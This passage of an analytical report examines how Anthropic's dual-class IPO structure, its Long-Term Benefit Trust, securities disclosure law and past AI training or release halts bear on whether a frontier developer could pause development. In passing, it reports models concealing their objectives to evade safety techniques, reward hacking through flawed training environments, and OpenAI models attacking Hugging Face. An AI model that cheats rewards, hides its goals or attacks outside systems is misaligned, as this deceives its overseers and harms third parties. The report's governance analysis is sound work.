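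| T | the Trust | elects and removes four of seven directors | no |

The general vote covers most matters that shareholders decide, including who fills the three board seats that the Trust does not control. The founders control this vote because their Class F share carries 50.1% of it, however many Class A shares Anthropic sells. Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Together, these Class A shares make up only roughly 9% of the company.

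Public shareholders can vote on the same matters, but they cannot win unless the founders side with them or are divided. According to the prospectus, as quoted by Lichtenberg, public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Amazon and Google have even less say, although Zinner puts their holdings at 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock.

Unless most of the founders agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If 70% of Class A votes went to one candidate for the board and 30% to another, the founders' 50.1% would be split the same way, and the first candidate would win. A split among the founders is therefore the main way for the public to decide an election.

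### The final terms of the listing

Anthropic went public in November at $83 per share, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (AP, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). Trading opened on November 19 at $111.50, 34% above the offering price (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). The shares closed the next day at $88.91.

NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that Anthropic sold $26 billion of shares privately, in addition to its $81.3 billion public offering. The private buyers were Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. All of them received Class N shares, which give them no say in a pause.

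The underwriters, the banks that ran the offering, also bought extra shares. Zinner reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion in all after fees. Adding its cash at the end of September brings the total to about $249 billion, $38 billion more than the estimate based on the public offering alone. In the long halt considered earlier, Anthropic would run out of money around the middle of 2030 instead of the end of 2029.

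Part of the private sale replaced financing that Anthropic could have drawn later. Google paid about $10 billion, which halved the amount tied to Anthropic's revenue targets, so a pause that made Anthropic miss those targets would put less money at risk than before.

### The Trust wants a pause and the founders do not

Suppose the trustees conclude that Claude's role in designing its successor has become too dangerous, and all seven founders disagree. The trustees first have to persuade their four directors. If all four agree, the board can order a halt by four votes to three, and the founders' 50.1% of the general vote cannot reverse it. The law would also protect the directors if they were well informed and had no conflict of interest.

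If one of the four refuses, the vote fails. The Trust could remove that director and appoint someone else, but it would have to find someone willing to join the board during a fight with the founders. It should not ask candidates to promise to vote for the halt, because a director has to judge the evidence independently. The replacement might take months, as the Trust took at least four months to replace Kreps.

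The founders would still be running the company. A board can check fairly easily whether Anthropic has released a model, but it would have more trouble checking whether thousands of agents had stopped doing research, especially if the executives reporting to it thought the order to stop was a mistake. The board could dismiss Amodei if he defied it, but that might cause many employees to leave.

*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recalls that most of the OpenAI directors who fired Altman in 2023 soon lost their own seats. Anthropic's directors would be somewhat safer, because the Trust appoints them and the founders cannot dismiss the trustees. That protection would not help much if the directors halted the work at Anthropic and its researchers left, because they could continue it at a rival.

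The founders might also try to overrule the Trust formally. According to Mowshowitz, the new structure lets them do so if the employees join them, so Anthropic's employees would decide the outcome of a serious conflict. A long pause would reduce the value of the employees' shares, which gives them a reason to side with the founders, but some might share the trustees' fears.

Reports before the filing said that changing or ending the Trust would take 85% of shareholders' votes. If that threshold applied to the general vote, the founders, with 50.1%, would also need about 70% of the Class A votes. Outside shareholders could not reach 85% without the founders, because outsiders can never have more than 49.9%.

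The two accounts agree that investors angry about a halt cannot abolish the Trust by themselves. The founders can't either, but any coalition that could would have to include them.

### The founders want a pause and outside shareholders do not

This is the easiest of the three conflicts to resolve. As chief executive, Amodei could hold back a model or delay a training run without asking shareholders. If the decision went to the board, the three directors whose election the founders control would need one more vote, from a director chosen by the Trust. That director would be more likely than most to provide it, because the Trust is devoted to humanity's long-term benefit.

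Outside shareholders could not force the company to restart. Even if all of them voted for new directors, they would lose by at least 50.1% to 49.9%, since the founders also vote their own Class A shares. If the founders split their votes and outside shareholders won all three general seats, the Trust's directors would still outnumber theirs by four to three. Outside shareholders also could not end Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation, because that takes a majority of the votes.

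Shareholders with $2 million of stock could sue, though they would probably lose. Their only other option is to sell. A lower share price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and harder to keep staff who are paid in shares, but neither problem would be urgent for a company with $249 billion.

The pressure would grow over time. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expects Anthropic to spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it burns through billions. The founders' votes stop investors from taking control, but they don't oblige anyone to buy more shares. If a pause lasted until Anthropic needed new money, investors could make resuming research a condition of providing it.

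### The founders have left

The seven founders' control has no fixed end date, but their Class F share lapses if the number of founders in the company that holds it stays below three for 90 days. If the fifth founder left that company on March 1, leaving two, the share would lapse around May 30 unless someone rejoined.

Lichtenberg reports that each founder can give away 98% of their shares and still keep a say. A founder with 240 million shares would have 4.8 million left, worth about $400 million at the offering price.

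Once the Class F share is gone, the holders of Class A shares alone elect three directors. The Trust still elects four, because its share does not expire, and Mowshowitz concludes that the Trust would then run Anthropic. The Trust would be in a stronger position to obtain a pause than in the other two cases, because there would be no founders on the board or in management to oppose it.

But the founders' departure would also leave the Trust less protected from investors. While the founders hold a majority, nobody can change the structure through a general vote without them. After they leave, large investors could form a majority themselves. Those investors might also gain votes as Amazon and Google sold their stock, because Class N shares generally become Class A shares when an unrelated buyer acquires them. Whether they could then weaken the Trust would depend on the rules for changing it,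 and on how the employees voted if they still could.

The directors elected by the public would probably argue against an expensive pause, and the new chief executive might agree with them. The Trust's four directors could outvote them only if they all voted together and none of their seats was empty.

### What Anthropic tells investors about stopping

The prospectus warns investors that profit may not always come first. Its cover sets out the directors' balancing duty and says the Trust exists so that management "responsibly balances its goals as a public benefit corporation". An investor who later objected to a pause could hardly claim to be unaware that Anthropic might give up revenue for safety.

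That wording allows Anthropic's directors to put the mission before profit in a particular decision but does not require them to, as OpenAI's charter does on safety and security. Anthropic's directors could weigh all the interests and still lawfully reject a pause because of its cost to shareholders.

The filing describes risks that might make a pause necessary. Nolan quotes its warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and adds that some people inside Anthropic share this concern. The company also says that models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and that it may become less able to measure whether they are aligned. If the board paused for these reasons, it would be responding to a risk that investors had agreed to bear.

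Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will act alone on only one part of the *Pacing the Frontier* agenda, letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and will do the rest only if the whole industry does. He also accuses Anthropic of "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety" to look more like a normal business.

This criticism is plausible, although a company's lawyers have reasons to avoid promises in a prospectus. If Anthropic had told investors that it would stop at a given threshold and then carried on, they could have accused it of misleading them. Vague language leaves the company free to pause or continue, which makes a pause legally easier but less certain. Amodei was more emphatic at the Nasdaq ceremony on November 19, where NPR quotes him as saying that AI will go very differently if people are "obsessed with safety" than if they pay it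 little attention.

In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Fortune), Sharma (2026) urges investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. This is a better test than whether the authority exists, because a company can easily delay a model when its sales are growing by nearly half in a quarter. Anthropic has not yet had to choose between delaying a model and disappointing public shareholders.

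### Protection from the market, or power for the founders?

The founders' votes were designed partly for this kind of conflict. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reported in August that the votes were meant to help insulate Amodei and his co-founders from outside shareholders. Popular AI accepts that this could protect long-term research from demands for faster returns, but objects that it leaves important safety decisions to a very small group.

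At $83 a share, the 240 million shares held by each of the seven founders are worth about $19.9 billion. If a one-year delay cut Anthropic's value by 10.7%, as in the earlier example, each founder would lose about $2.1 billion. If customers also left for good and the loss reached 28.6%, each would lose about $5.7 billion. A founder deciding whether to pause therefore has much more of their own money at stake than almost any outside shareholder.

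However, each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their shares. That would leave 48 million shares, worth about $4 billion, and the one-year delay would reduce their value by about $430 million. Someone with $4 billion could lose that much without living any differently. The pledge therefore weakens the personal motive to avoid a pause, but it adds a charitable one, because the causes that received the other 80% would also lose money.

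The same is true of Anthropic's new Public Benefit Fund. It holds 846.8 million Class N shares, worth about $70 billion at the offering price, and a 10.7% fall in the share price would cost it $7.5 billion. The fund has no general vote, unlike the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI and controls it. The Trust has the votes but no financial stake, so it does not face this conflict when it chooses directors.

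The founders' belief that they must keep up with rivals is probably a bigger obstacle to a pause than their wealth. Anthropic argued in its June essay that stopping alone would mostly change who leads, and a founder who gave away every share could still believe that. Anthropic's structure removes outside shareholders' ability to prevent a pause, so the choice depends more on whether the founders are right about competition. Only the Trust has the formal power to act on a different judgment.

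### Is the Trust powerless?

Critics on LessWrong have argued since 2024 that the Trust might be powerless. Anthropic had not published the Trust's governing agreement, and shareholders with a large enough majority could apparently change it without the trustees' consent. If the founders and a few big investors together held that majority, they could have removed the trustees' power as soon as the trustees tried to use it. The Trust had also been slow to fill the seats it was entitled to.

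The charter in force before the listing partly settled this. As loops explains, it gave other shareholders no way to override the Trust and required the Trust's consent to convert the Class T share into ordinary stock. Any power to dismantle the Trust therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished in early October. A separate voting agreement, also unpublished, might have limited whom the Trust could appoint.

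The prospectus confirms that the Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board, and describes how trustees are chosen. It also rules out the simplest version of the critics' fear, in which Amazon, Google and other investors combine to abolish the Trust over a pause, because Amazon and Google have no general vote and the other investors remain a minority as long as the Class F share lasts.

The more realistic version still holds, because the founders may be able to overrule the Trust with the employees' help. The trustees would be most likely to both need and lose their power in a conflict with the founders. They would then have to convince Anthropic's employees that stopping was worth it.

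## Public shareholders and the law of disclosure

Anthropic's public shareholders cannot vote down a pause, but they can sue if the company misled them about one. A company that sells shares to the public has to describe its business and risks accurately, first in its prospectus and then in regular reports. It does not have to carry out every plan it describes. If it honestly announced a date for an automated researcher and later paused, it would probably defeat a suit over the missed date. If it advertised a pause pledge while secretly ignoring it, it would face a greater legal risk, but usually only after an accident had lowered the share price.

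### What shareholders have to prove

Disclosure law covers material facts, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that whether a possible future event is material depends on how likely it is and how much it would matter. If a halt had a 10% chance of happening and would cut the share price by 30%, the expected loss would be 3%, or $45 billion for a company worth $1.5 trillion. A court could easily find that risk material.

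A company does not have to announce every material fact as soon as it arises. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can sue over an omission under Rule 10b-5, the main antifraud rule, only if it made a statement misleading. A board could therefore discuss a pause in private, but the chief executive could not meanwhile tell analysts that research was going ahead as planned. Directors and employees who knew about the discussion could not sell their shares until the company announced the result.

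Investors have two main ways to sue, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, can bring its own case.

| | Section 11 suit | Rule 10b-5 suit | SEC action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | the prospectus and the filing it belongs to | anything the company tells investors | both |
| Must the company have known or been reckless? | no | yes | depends on the charge |
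| Must investors have lost money? | yes | yes | no |
| Safe harbor for forecasts | not in an initial offering | yes, if the company already files public reports | no |

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 is the harshest on the company, which is liable even for an honest mistake, but it limits the damages. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and they closed at just over $97 on the first day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). If a false statement in the prospectus came to light and the price fell to $60, someone who had bought at $97 would have lost $37 a share but could recover at most $23, the difference between $60 and the offering price. Across the roughly 980 million shares in the offering, that is about $22.5 billion, or roughly a tenth of the cash Anthropic had after going public. The company could reduce this by showing that part of the fall had causes other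 than the false statement.

### Missing the date for an automated researcher

A forecast does not count as a false statement just because it turns out wrong. Congress strengthened this protection in 1995 with a safe harbor for forward-looking statements, such as forecasts and plans. The safe harbor covers a statement if the company labels it as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without the warnings, investors have to prove that the company knew the statement was false.

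The closest precedent is *Wochos v. Tesla* (2021). In 2017 Tesla said it was on track to make 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of the year, but it missed the target badly. Shareholders argued that Tesla's executives had known the production line was far from ready. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the suit because the safe harbor covered both the goal and the claim to be on track. A target date for an automated researcher is the same kind of statement. A pause would be even weaker evidence of dishonesty than a slow production line, because the company might have met the date if it had not chosen to pause.

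This safe harbor covers only companies that already file public reports, so OpenAI cannot use it for the dates it announced in October 2025. But courts give similar protection to any forecast that comes with specific warnings, and Altman called the dates internal goals that OpenAI might miss.

A prospectus would be riskier. If OpenAI goes public in 2027 and repeats its goal of an automated researcher by March 2028, the safe harbor will not apply, because Congress excluded initial public offerings. Under Section 11, investors would not have to prove intent, but they would have to show that a statement was untrue or misleading when the offering took effect. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in such a filing is not untrue merely because it proves wrong, but can mislead if the company omits important facts about its basis. A prospectus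 that gave the 2028 date without mentioning the pledge to halt at the Critical threshold might therefore be misleading. OpenAI could largely solve this problem by stating the pledge alongside the date.

The company would also risk a lawsuit if it repeated the date after changing its mind. Suppose the board decides on January 5 to halt automated research, the chief executive tells analysts on January 20 that the 2028 target stands, and the company announces the halt on February 10. Investors who bought shares between January 20 and February 10 would have a good claim. The company could have avoided that claim by announcing the halt in January or by saying nothing about the target, so any liability would come from the false statement and not from the pause.

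Anthropic has less to fear from this kind of suit because it has given no date for automating its research.

### Breaking a pause pledge

Investors could also sue a company for continuing after it had promised to stop. They would first have to show that the promise was specific enough to rely on. Hewlett-Packard's shareholders sued after its chief executive, Mark Hurd, broke the ethics code he had promoted. A federal appeals court ruled in 2017 that such a code was aspirational and did not promise that everyone would obey it. A court might say the same about Lehane's statement that OpenAI "should" not pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it can do so safely. The Preparedness Framework's instruction to "halt further development" is more specific, but investors would still have to show that OpenAI did not mean it when it published the framework.

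A false claim about what the company is already doing is easier to challenge. If a listed developer kept running an automated researcher that its safety framework required it to stop, but stated in its annual report that it was following the framework, the safe harbor for forward-looking statements would not protect that statement, because it concerns the present.

Companies in other industries have paid to settle allegations that they misled investors with safety claims like this. After an explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine killed 29 people in 2010, shareholders sued, alleging that the company had misrepresented its safety record. A judge let the case proceed, and the company settled for $265 million. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle SEC charges that, after the first 737 MAX crash, it had misled investors about the plane's safety.

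Disclosure cases about AI have mostly concerned exaggerated claims about its abilities. In 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid the SEC a total of $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI. The next year the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a private shopping start-up, with telling investors that AI completed purchases when workers were making them by hand. A shareholder sued Apple in 2025, alleging that it had overstated how soon it could deliver an AI version of its assistant Siri. None of these cases involved a pause pledge, but the Nate case shows that what a private company tells investors about AI can also lead to fraud charges.

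These suits require investors to have lost money, so they are a poor way to enforce a pledge. A company that breaks its promise and releases a better model may see its share price rise, leaving investors no loss to sue over. OpenAI went ahead with Astra despite the model's Critical rating, and its success gave shareholders little reason to complain. A suit becomes realistic once the pledge has already failed and an accident has revealed that the company was not doing what it said.

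Regulators can act earlier because they do not have to show that investors lost anything. California's SB 53 also prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about their compliance with their own frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. That is trivial for these companies, but an official finding that a company had lied about safety could give investors evidence for a much larger lawsuit.

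### Warning investors before a pause

A company can reduce the risk of a suit by telling investors in advance that it may stop. The warning has to be specific, and it must not describe something that has already happened as a mere possibility. Alphabet was sued after it found a flaw that had exposed users' data on its social network Google+ and then told investors that its risks had not materially changed. An appeals court revived the suit in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. OpenAI has already partially halted training, so it should not describe halts as purely hypothetical in a prospectus.

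Anthropic's risk section is 69,800 words long, more than four times the length of Meta's in 2012 (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Length alone offers little protection. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies public offerings, says sprawling risk lists are common (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

Sharma describes a more useful passage, in which Anthropic tells investors that safety assessments may lead it to delay a release, restrict access to a model or withhold it from general use. This prepares investors well for a release halt, but less well for a halt to training or automated research. Mills reports that Anthropic also warned that missing certain compute obligations could trigger defaults on other agreements. If a long pause left the company unable to pay its suppliers, investors could not easily claim that it had hidden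 the danger.

SpaceX had at least as much reason to warn investors about a halt to its AI work. It told them that AI accounted for 93% of a potential market of $28.5 trillion, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026). But the AI risks that reporters picked out of its filings concerned unproven technology (Wang, 2026, *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable*) and the "spicy" mode of its chatbot, Grok (PC Gamer). Those warnings cover AI that fails or causes offense, so they would be a weak defense if SpaceX stopped research that was going well.

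SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, complained to the SEC that SpaceX's IPO filing did not mention that xAI's co-founders left after SpaceX bought the company (Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026)). Several AI safety groups had written to potential investors before the prospectus appeared. Page Hedley, who co-founded one of the groups, told WIRED that xAI's safety practices were the worst of the leading developers "nearly across the board". Hedley thought this could expose SpaceX to more trouble with regulators, and a halt ordered by a regulator would hurt investors as much as a voluntary one.

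Because prospectuses are public, anyone can check whether a company has warned of a pause and which kinds of pause the warning covers. If a company says it would stop at a dangerous threshold but leaves this out of its risk factors, outsiders have some reason to doubt that it takes the pledge seriously.

Warnings also protect a company that does not pause. Anthropic told investors that its models' abilities may advance faster than its safety measures, and that its safeguards "are incomplete", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). These warnings would make it harder for investors to argue after an accident that Anthropic had promised them safety.

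### Pressure from the market

Shareholders who have no legal claim can still sell. A listed company usually reports its results every quarter, which can make a short pause look worse than it is. In the earlier example, a three-month delay reduced Anthropic's value by 2.8%. But if a halt had kept third-quarter revenue at the second quarter's level, Anthropic would have reported no growth instead of growth of nearly 50%. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* predicts hostile earnings calls if OpenAI releases a stronger model first and analysts decide that Anthropic is too cautious.

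The market's first reactions suggest that Anthropic could withstand some of this. When the company's growth slowed in the third quarter, its estimated value on prediction markets fell by only about 4%, according to Mowshowitz, who thought that investors had already expected bad news. On its second day of trading, the share price fell by about 8%, although nobody had announced a pause. That fall was about three-quarters of the 10.7% loss estimated for a year's delay.

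Sharma suggests that before each launch, the board should ask the company's chief financial officer to work out how a 90-day delay would affect cash, forecasts and pay. This would be especially useful for pay, since founder control cannot protect the value of employees' shares.

Founder control is much more effective against activist investors, who typically buy a few percent of a company and threaten to replace its directors. Someone who bought every share in Anthropic's public offering would own about 5% of the company but would still lose the general vote to the founders. At SpaceX, Musk's Class B shares carry ten votes each and elect a majority of the board, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

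These defenses also work against activists who want more caution. CII (2026), a council of pension funds and other large investors with about $5.2 trillion between them, wrote to SpaceX on June 9 with concerns about its filing. SpaceX listed three days later and raised $75 billion.

Anthropic's shareholders would have particular trouble defending the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Sharma explains that outside investors can enforce the trust agreement in court only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep them throughout the case. About a third of Anthropic's stock has no general vote, so a 10% stake in the rest could cost as much as $100 billion. An investor with $2 million in shares could sue the directors for neglecting the public benefit, but not to enforce the Trust's own rules.

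Index funds put the least pressure on a company not to pause. They hold every company in a stock index, roughly in proportion to its size, so they have to buy a newcomer whatever they think of its plans. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) pointed out that SpaceX's listing would let investors see how new index rules work in practice. These rules speed up entry for very large companies. If a pause cut the share price by 20%, the company's weight in the index would also fall, so the funds would not have to sell any shares. Their managers could vote against directors who supported the pause, but they would be outvoted at Anthropic and SpaceX.

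## What happened when companies slowed or stopped

OpenAI and Anthropic have both withheld models and interrupted training, mostly for a few weeks at a time. Neither is known to have defaulted on a contract or lost a major investor as a result. But none of these halts lasted a year or stopped AI from doing research. Staff and investors resisted most strongly in 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, but that decision did not involve a pause.

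| Case | What stopped | Who decided | How long | Investors, suppliers and staff | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's dismissal of Altman, November 2023 | no AI work | nonprofit board | five days | Microsoft offered jobs; nearly all staff threatened to leave | three directors lost their seats |
| Anthropic's policy change, February 2026 | nothing; Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause | Anthropic | still in effect | investors later paid a higher price | none known |
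| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | general release | Anthropic | about two months | investors put in $65 billion | unknown |
| US order, June 2026 | access to two Anthropic models | US government | 19 days | Amazon helped trigger it; no known defaults | perhaps a few hundred million dollars in sales |
| OpenAI safety committee's delays, before May 2026 | two releases | the committee | unknown | no resistance, according to its chair | unknown |
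| OpenAI's training halt, summer 2026 | some training of its newest models | OpenAI | two weeks, longer for the largest run | no known withdrawal | probably under $1 billion in idle computing |
| Anthropic's training halt, summer 2026 | higher-risk training | Anthropic | several weeks | record share offering in November | unknown |

### OpenAI's board dismisses Altman

On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors on OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They did not halt any training or withdraw any product. A law firm that later reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. The case is still relevant because a board that wanted a pause might have to dismiss a chief executive who opposed it.

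A board that wanted to slow AI development might also want a new chief executive who agreed with it. Emmett Shear, whom OpenAI's board named interim chief executive in November 2023, had publicly argued for slowing AI development drastically, but he held the job for about three days.

Investors could not vote to reverse the decision. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board. It offered jobs to Altman and to Brockman, who had resigned in protest, and then to any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them, at the same pay. Microsoft also had a license to OpenAI's technology and the data centers to run it, so anyone who left could have continued much of the work there. Other investors reportedly considered suing the board, but none is known to have done so.

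More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Many of them had money at stake. OpenAI paid its staff partly in units that entitled them to a share of future profits, and a group led by the investment firm Thrive Capital was about to buy some of these units from employees at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, about three times its valuation early in the year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt.

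The employees probably had motives besides money. Many were loyal to Altman, and the directors never explained their decision to the staff's satisfaction. Even Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed the letter.

Within five days of dismissing Altman, OpenAI's board agreed to reinstate him, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. The share sale went ahead in early 2024 at a valuation of at least $80 billion, so staff and investors lost very little.

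Microsoft's offer was powerful because it let employees keep their pay and continue the same work. Any rival with spare chips could make a similar offer to the staff of a company that paused. The number who accepted would depend on how many employees thought the pause was a mistake, and by 2026 many researchers at the leading companies were asking for a way to slow down.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

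In February 2026 Anthropic removed the pause commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic wrote in the first version, from September 2023, that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic is not known to have halted training under that commitment in the 29 months it lasted.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* sets the policy's revisions beside the company's rising valuation. The table adds the versions from 2024 and 2025.

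| Version | Main change | Latest valuation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | implied commitment to pause | about $4 billion |
| 2.0, October 2024 | less precise thresholds | about $18 billion |
| 2.1 and 2.2, spring 2025 | new thresholds for weapons and AI research; narrower protection against theft by insiders | $61.5 billion |
| 3.0, February 2026 | no commitment to pause | $380 billion |
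| 3.2, later in 2026 | the Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand outside review of risk reports | $380 billion or more |

Changes to the policy require approval from Anthropic's board, which must first consult the Trust. Directors chosen by the Trust did not yet hold a majority of the board. Version 3.0 of the policy replaced the commitment with regular risk reports, recommendations for the whole industry, and safety goals that Anthropic calls nonbinding.

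Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments" while "competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues in the policy that if only careful developers stop, those with the weakest protections will take the lead.

GovAI, a research group that studies AI governance, largely accepted this reasoning. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, GovAI judged that Anthropic had not weakened any safeguard already in place, and that stating its limits honestly was better than making a promise it would not keep. But GovAI also warned that other companies had modeled their policies on Anthropic's and might now drop their own commitments.

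Outside critics had noticed the policy weakening before Anthropic dropped the promise. SaferAI, which rates developers' risk management, lowered the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9 after version 2.0, and to 1.7 a year later. Investors apparently took no notice. On a prediction market, the probability that Anthropic would ever pause under the policy fell from about a third to 2% as Anthropic revised it.

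There is also no clear sign that investors rewarded Anthropic for dropping the commitment. Its valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May, but its annualized revenue rose from $14 billion to $47 billion. Investors paid about 27 times revenue before the change and 21 times afterward, so revenue growth alone can explain the higher valuation. The lower multiple does not prove that investors were indifferent to the change, because fast-growing companies often become cheaper relative to revenue as they get larger.

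### Claude Mythos Preview stays restricted

In April 2026, two months after dropping the commitment, Anthropic limited its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organizations because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. About 200 organizations in more than 15 countries eventually got access through Project Glasswing, a program meant to help them secure their software.

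The restriction lasted about two months. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, Anthropic kept Mythos 5, the version without those safeguards, restricted because it considered the danger of cyberattacks too great.

Investors and suppliers kept funding Anthropic while its best model was off the market. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists $5 billion from Amazon on April 20 and a $65 billion funding round on May 28 that included Amazon's money. Anthropic's annualized revenue passed $30 billion in April and $47 billion in May, so sales of its other models were growing quickly.

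Anthropic lost revenue by not releasing the model more widely, but nobody outside the company can say how much. The loss may have been small, because computing capacity was scarce enough that Anthropic might have struggled to serve a larger model to everyone, and because the restriction was good publicity for the model's abilities. Anthropic kept using Mythos Preview in its own research, so halting the release did not slow automated research.

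Some of its research did slow down that spring. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had started creating reinforcement learning environments faster than it could check them. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks repeatedly and receives rewards for good results. If a flaw in a task lets the model earn the reward by cheating, training can teach it to cheat.

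In April Anthropic froze all changes to these environments for about a month and rebuilt the system behind them. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. Most teams had returned to their usual work by early summer.

This was a slowdown, not a full training halt, but it took skilled staff away from products while Anthropic was raising record amounts of money. Investors were evidently willing to buy shares in a company that did this for a month or two, though it is unclear how much they knew at the time.

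### The US government takes two models offline

A government order forced the next halt. On June 12, three days after Fable's release, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 because it feared someone could get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably separate its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

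In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the order. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to give federal authorities future frontier models to test before release.

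Amazon's report to the White House had helped cause the shutdown, even though more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter had come from its stake in Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). Amazon's financial interest did not stop it from making a report that hurt Anthropic.

No supplier is known to have declared Anthropic in default, and Anthropic is not known to have asked a supplier to excuse it from payments. It had little reason to ask, since it could use the same chips to run its other models.

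The 19-day shutdown's effect on revenue was too small to see in Anthropic's published totals. The company's annualized revenue rose from $47 billion in May to more than $65 billion in July, according to Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*. Anthropic took in about $127 million a day in the second quarter. If Fable and Mythos would have added 10% to that, the shutdown cost about $240 million in sales, or 2% of the quarter's revenue. The actual loss depends on how quickly customers would have adopted Fable, which had been on sale for only three days. Withdrawing a model that customers had relied on for a year could cost much more.

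FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) estimated the effect of the order before anyone knew how long the order would last. Its central forecast for Anthropic's annual revenue rate in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion, partly because the company's popular coding tool ran mostly on models the order did not affect. But its pessimistic forecast for Anthropic's value after a listing fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, and its estimated chance of a listing by late May 2027 fell from 88% to 78%. When the government lifted the order, the pessimistic valuation rose back to about $720 billion.

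These are one forecaster's estimates, but they suggest that investors would fear a halt with no known end much more than the sales lost in 19 days. AP reported that Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, well above FutureSearch's central forecast of $1.1 trillion.

The safeguards Anthropic kept may have hurt its business more than the shutdown did. The company requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable to investigate misuse, and it has acknowledged that this hurts it with customers. Mowshowitz lists the retention rule, but not the June order, among the reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter.

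The order was also unusual because it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. If Anthropic applied it internally, some researchers would have lost access at work to two of the company's best models. That would have been a very limited halt to research automation, since their colleagues could have continued. Anthropic has not said how much research the order delayed.

An imposed halt is easier on a company than a voluntary one in some respects. Customers and shareholders could blame the government rather than the board, and Anthropic could say it was doing everything possible to restore service. The government's order left rivals free to continue, so Anthropic faced the competitive risk of stopping alone, but for less than three weeks.

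### The safety committee delays two OpenAI models

Zico Kolter, chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), testified on May 12, 2026 that the committee had formally requested two delays and met no resistance. According to the testimony quoted by Not For Private Gain, the committee also caused delays "many other times" by asking for more information before finishing a review.

Outsiders do not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, so they cannot estimate the cost of the delays. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that it was postponing a model that anyone would be able to download, saying the model needed more safety tests. It released the model less than a month later. Outsiders do not know whether this was one of Kolter's two cases.

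The delays did not stop OpenAI from raising money. Its valuation rose to $852 billion between August 2024, when Kolter joined the board, and the testimony. But if investors never learned about the delays, their continued support is weak evidence of how they would react to one. The lack of resistance is also weaker evidence if each delay lasted only a few days, because a company loses little by releasing a model a week later than planned.

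### Training halts in the summer of 2026

After its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI immediately stopped some work, including runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or reach the internet from its research clusters. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release.

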